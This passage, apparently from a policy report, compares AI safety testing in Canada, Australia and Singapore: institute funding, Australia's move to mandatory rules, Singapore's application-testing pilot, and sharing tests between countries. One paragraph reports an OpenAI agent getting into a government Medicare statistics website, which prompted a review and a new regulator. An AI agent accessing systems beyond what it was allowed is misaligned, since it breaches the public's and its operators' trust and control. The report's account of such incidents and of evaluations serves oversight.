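This goes further than RAND's advice, but some of the bets conflict. One bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, and one for Precarious Precipice is to agree international limits on adoption. A government can draft both policies but can't carry out both. Several other bets are treaties that would need the United States and China to take part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" but give no figures, and the costs must differ greatly between a shutdown procedure and a slower economy.

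### What Canada has built

Canada's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The money had been in the April budget, about seven months earlier. When the institute opened, the government was still deciding whether to test models before their release, a senior official told The Logic.

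C$10 million a year would pay for about 30 technical specialists at US$250,000 each and leave nothing for computing power. The institute instead relies heavily on researchers elsewhere. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the AI minister, lists 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection, autonomous agents and new benchmarks. The institute also funds academics through the research organisation CIFAR, which awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). A further C$1 million supports four Canadian projects in Britain's Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

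These grants train people who will be useful whenever human-level AI arrives, but they don't create a team that can examine a new model within a week. The government took a step towards one in its AI strategy of June 2026, which pledged C$50 million for the institute (McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). According to Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, part of the money will go to model evaluations and monitoring new risks. It is unclear whether this comes on top of the original C$50 million. If it does, and also covers five years, the yearly budget would double.

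Canada has no law requiring developers to cooperate. An AI bill introduced in 2022 never passed, and Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found no concrete timetable for safety regulation in the new strategy. The institute has a cooperation agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but the models that most worry security officials come from American companies.

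### An advocacy group's 18-month plan

AIGS Canada, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, wants the government to plan for the early forecasts of AGI. In the group's October 2025 white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, Tessari L'Allié (2025) writes that AGI could arrive in one to three years and that governments might have less than 18 months (until April 2027 at the latest) to agree on a global response.

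The plan called for a permanent AGI task force chaired by the prime minister, global talks with a summit by early 2026, stronger defences and public finances at home, and a national consultation, all by the end of September 2026. Tessari L'Allié argues that Canada would make a good neutral broker because it is well regarded internationally and unlikely to build AGI first.

Governments have since taken some similar steps. Britain is setting up a cabinet committee that its prime minister will chair. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened ministers from like-minded countries, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations General Assembly.

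The white paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and that the companies could be wrong. If they are, a task force and a consultation would waste little time. The plan also recommends reassessing every major government project that AGI might disrupt, which would take far more of ministers' time. The plan includes little on testing, although a country that brokers a deal between rivals needs a way to check each side's claims. Without its own evaluators, Canada would have to rely on others for that evidence too.

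### Australia's two reversals

Australia was moving towards compulsory assurance before it had an institute. Ed Husic, then industry minister, planned ten mandatory "guardrails" that, according to Region (2025), would have required developers to plan for risks, test their systems, handle complaints and accept third-party assessments. Technology companies objected, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against the guardrails.

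The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, and a week later it used its National AI Plan to drop the guardrails. MLex (2025) reported that the plan gave the institute A$29.9 million (US$19.5 million) and scheduled it to open in early 2026. Spread over four years, that would be less than US$5 million a year, half the budget of the American testing centre.

The institute was to be a technical and coordinating hub alongside existing regulators, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. It would follow developments in AI, give regulators independent advice and identify laws that needed updating (techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*). Ministers didn't need a forecast of human-level AI to justify this work. They kept the relatively inexpensive institute while postponing the costly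 mandate, which was sensible if progress was slow or the institute could warn them early enough to legislate.

Australia's light-touch policy lasted seven and a half months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, an Office of AI in his department, and legislation early in 2027 (Sinha and Maguire, 2026, *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*). He said the standards would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (Gadens, *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*). White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interprets the change as a decision that AI needs its own laws.

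A month earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent had got into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics, which OpenAI says was unintentional. Ministers commissioned a review in September, after the company had told them about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The incident therefore probably doesn't explain the July announcement, but it strongly influenced what came next.

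On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a dedicated AI safety regulator, but it did not publish the review's findings. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the 2027 legislation to require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of models, with penalties still to be decided. The review recommends only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory. The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (Associated Press, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

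A condition of entry suits a country with few evaluators, since companies would have to supply much of the evidence. The Medicare case also suggests that reporting may help such a country more than testing. The institute could have examined OpenAI's models for months without learning that an agent had entered a particular portal, but the company could have quickly told ministers. A legal reporting deadline would help only once the company noticed the intrusion, though. The compulsory evaluations also still need evaluators, and if Parliament sets a start date before anyone knows who will carry them out, Australia could repeat the European Union's experience with its high-risk rules.

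### Singapore's tests for finished applications

Singapore has put most of its assurance effort into AI applications, which it can test without a foreign laboratory's permission. A hospital or bank that builds a chatbot on an American model can let a tester examine the chatbot, even if nobody in Singapore saw the model before its release.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore's digital regulator, introduced a testing kit called AI Verify in 2022. It combines technical tests, for example of fairness and robustness, with questions about how a company manages its AI. Companies run the kit on their own systems, so they don't have to hand over their data. The kit sets no pass mark and doesn't certify that a system is safe. In 2024 the authority released Project Moonshot, a second tool, for testing large language models. It runs benchmarks and helps testers try to provoke bad answers.

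In February 2025 the authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how such testing works in practice. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked on a real application, such as a tool that summarises medical records, and had to decide which risks mattered, how to measure them and what data to use.

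The foundation published four main lessons that May. The first was to choose tests that suit the application, because a general safety benchmark may miss an error that would harm a particular hospital's patients. The second was that suitable test data rarely exists, so testers had to create realistic cases, often with help from people who knew the work. The third was to test the application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. If a chatbot searches a company's documents before it replies, a wrong answer may come from the search or from the model, and each needs a different fix. The fourth was that using one language model to grade another's answers makes large tests practical, but a person must check a sample of the grades.

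The participants were volunteers, and the pilot did not establish whether applications that tested well later caused fewer problems. But it produced practical advice about four months after it began, whereas Britain's assurance consortium took nine months to convene. The authority turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025.

The pilot provides little evidence about whether a frontier model can help build a weapon or would deceive its operators. Even an application test can become out of date as soon as the American developer updates the underlying model. Singapore also has an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, which does more fundamental research and takes part in international testing.

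### How the three plans compare

None of the three governments has tied its testing budget to a forecast. The Canadian workshop comes closest, but its findings are not government policy.

| | Canada | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of timelines | No official date; workshop says to prepare for AGI or ASI within five years | No official date | No official date |
| Spending | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million pledged in 2026 that may overlap | A$29.9 million to establish the institute | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute |
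| Lead time | Seven months from budget to opening; wider model evaluations still planned in June 2026 | A few months planned from announcement to opening; legislation due in early 2027 | Three years from the first testing kit to the pilot's results |
| Dependence on foreign access | High for frontier models, despite the agreement with Cohere | High, but entry to the market may become conditional on evaluation | Low for applications, high for frontier models |

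If an automated coder exists by spring 2028, Australia might have a regulator that is a few months old, and Canada and Singapore would depend on what allies and companies chose to tell them. If human-level AI takes until 2050, Singapore's approach looks strongest, because its firms will have spent a quarter of a century testing the products people use. Canada's researchers would also have had time to become evaluators. Australia would have less reason to regret waiting for its institute's advice in 2025, though the Medicare incident shows that agents can cause trouble well before AI reaches human level.

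### Sharing tests through the international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Canada, Australia, Singapore, the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. Governments announced it in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. A country can contribute without a large institute. Australia and Canada were already leading the network's research on AI-generated content when they published an agenda in July 2025, four months before Australia announced its own institute.

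In a joint test, several institutes run the same questions or tasks on the same model and compare results. The first exercise, led by American, British and Singaporean staff in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The testers found that small differences in method could change the scores, so one country can't safely adopt another's scores without knowing the method behind them. The Canadian institute published advice in July 2026 on what evaluators should disclose, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

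Sharing works best in language testing. Singapore and Britain have led multilingual evaluations to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Small countries have speakers and local knowledge that a laboratory in San Francisco may lack, and none of this work is secret. Common methods carry a risk, since a flaw in a shared test could mislead ten governments at once. Participants in the Ottawa workshop wanted allies to avoid locking themselves into one way of testing.

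Sharing is much harder for unreleased models and dangerous abilities. An institute can send its test questions to another institute, but it can't pass on a model that a developer has lent it. Some tests for weapons-related abilities rely on classified knowledge, which governments share only with close allies. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they agreed to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore doesn't belong to the alliance, and neither do most of the network's members. Even between Britain and Canada, cooperation on testing is tentative. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promises regular exchanges on frontier capabilities but says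 only that the countries will explore coordinated evaluations.

Britain has offered other countries its institute's expertise but can't guarantee them access to American models. When the White House had companies withhold new models from the British institute in September 2026, any government relying on the institute's results would have lost those too. Adding more partners gives little protection against this, because nearly all of them depend on the same few American companies.
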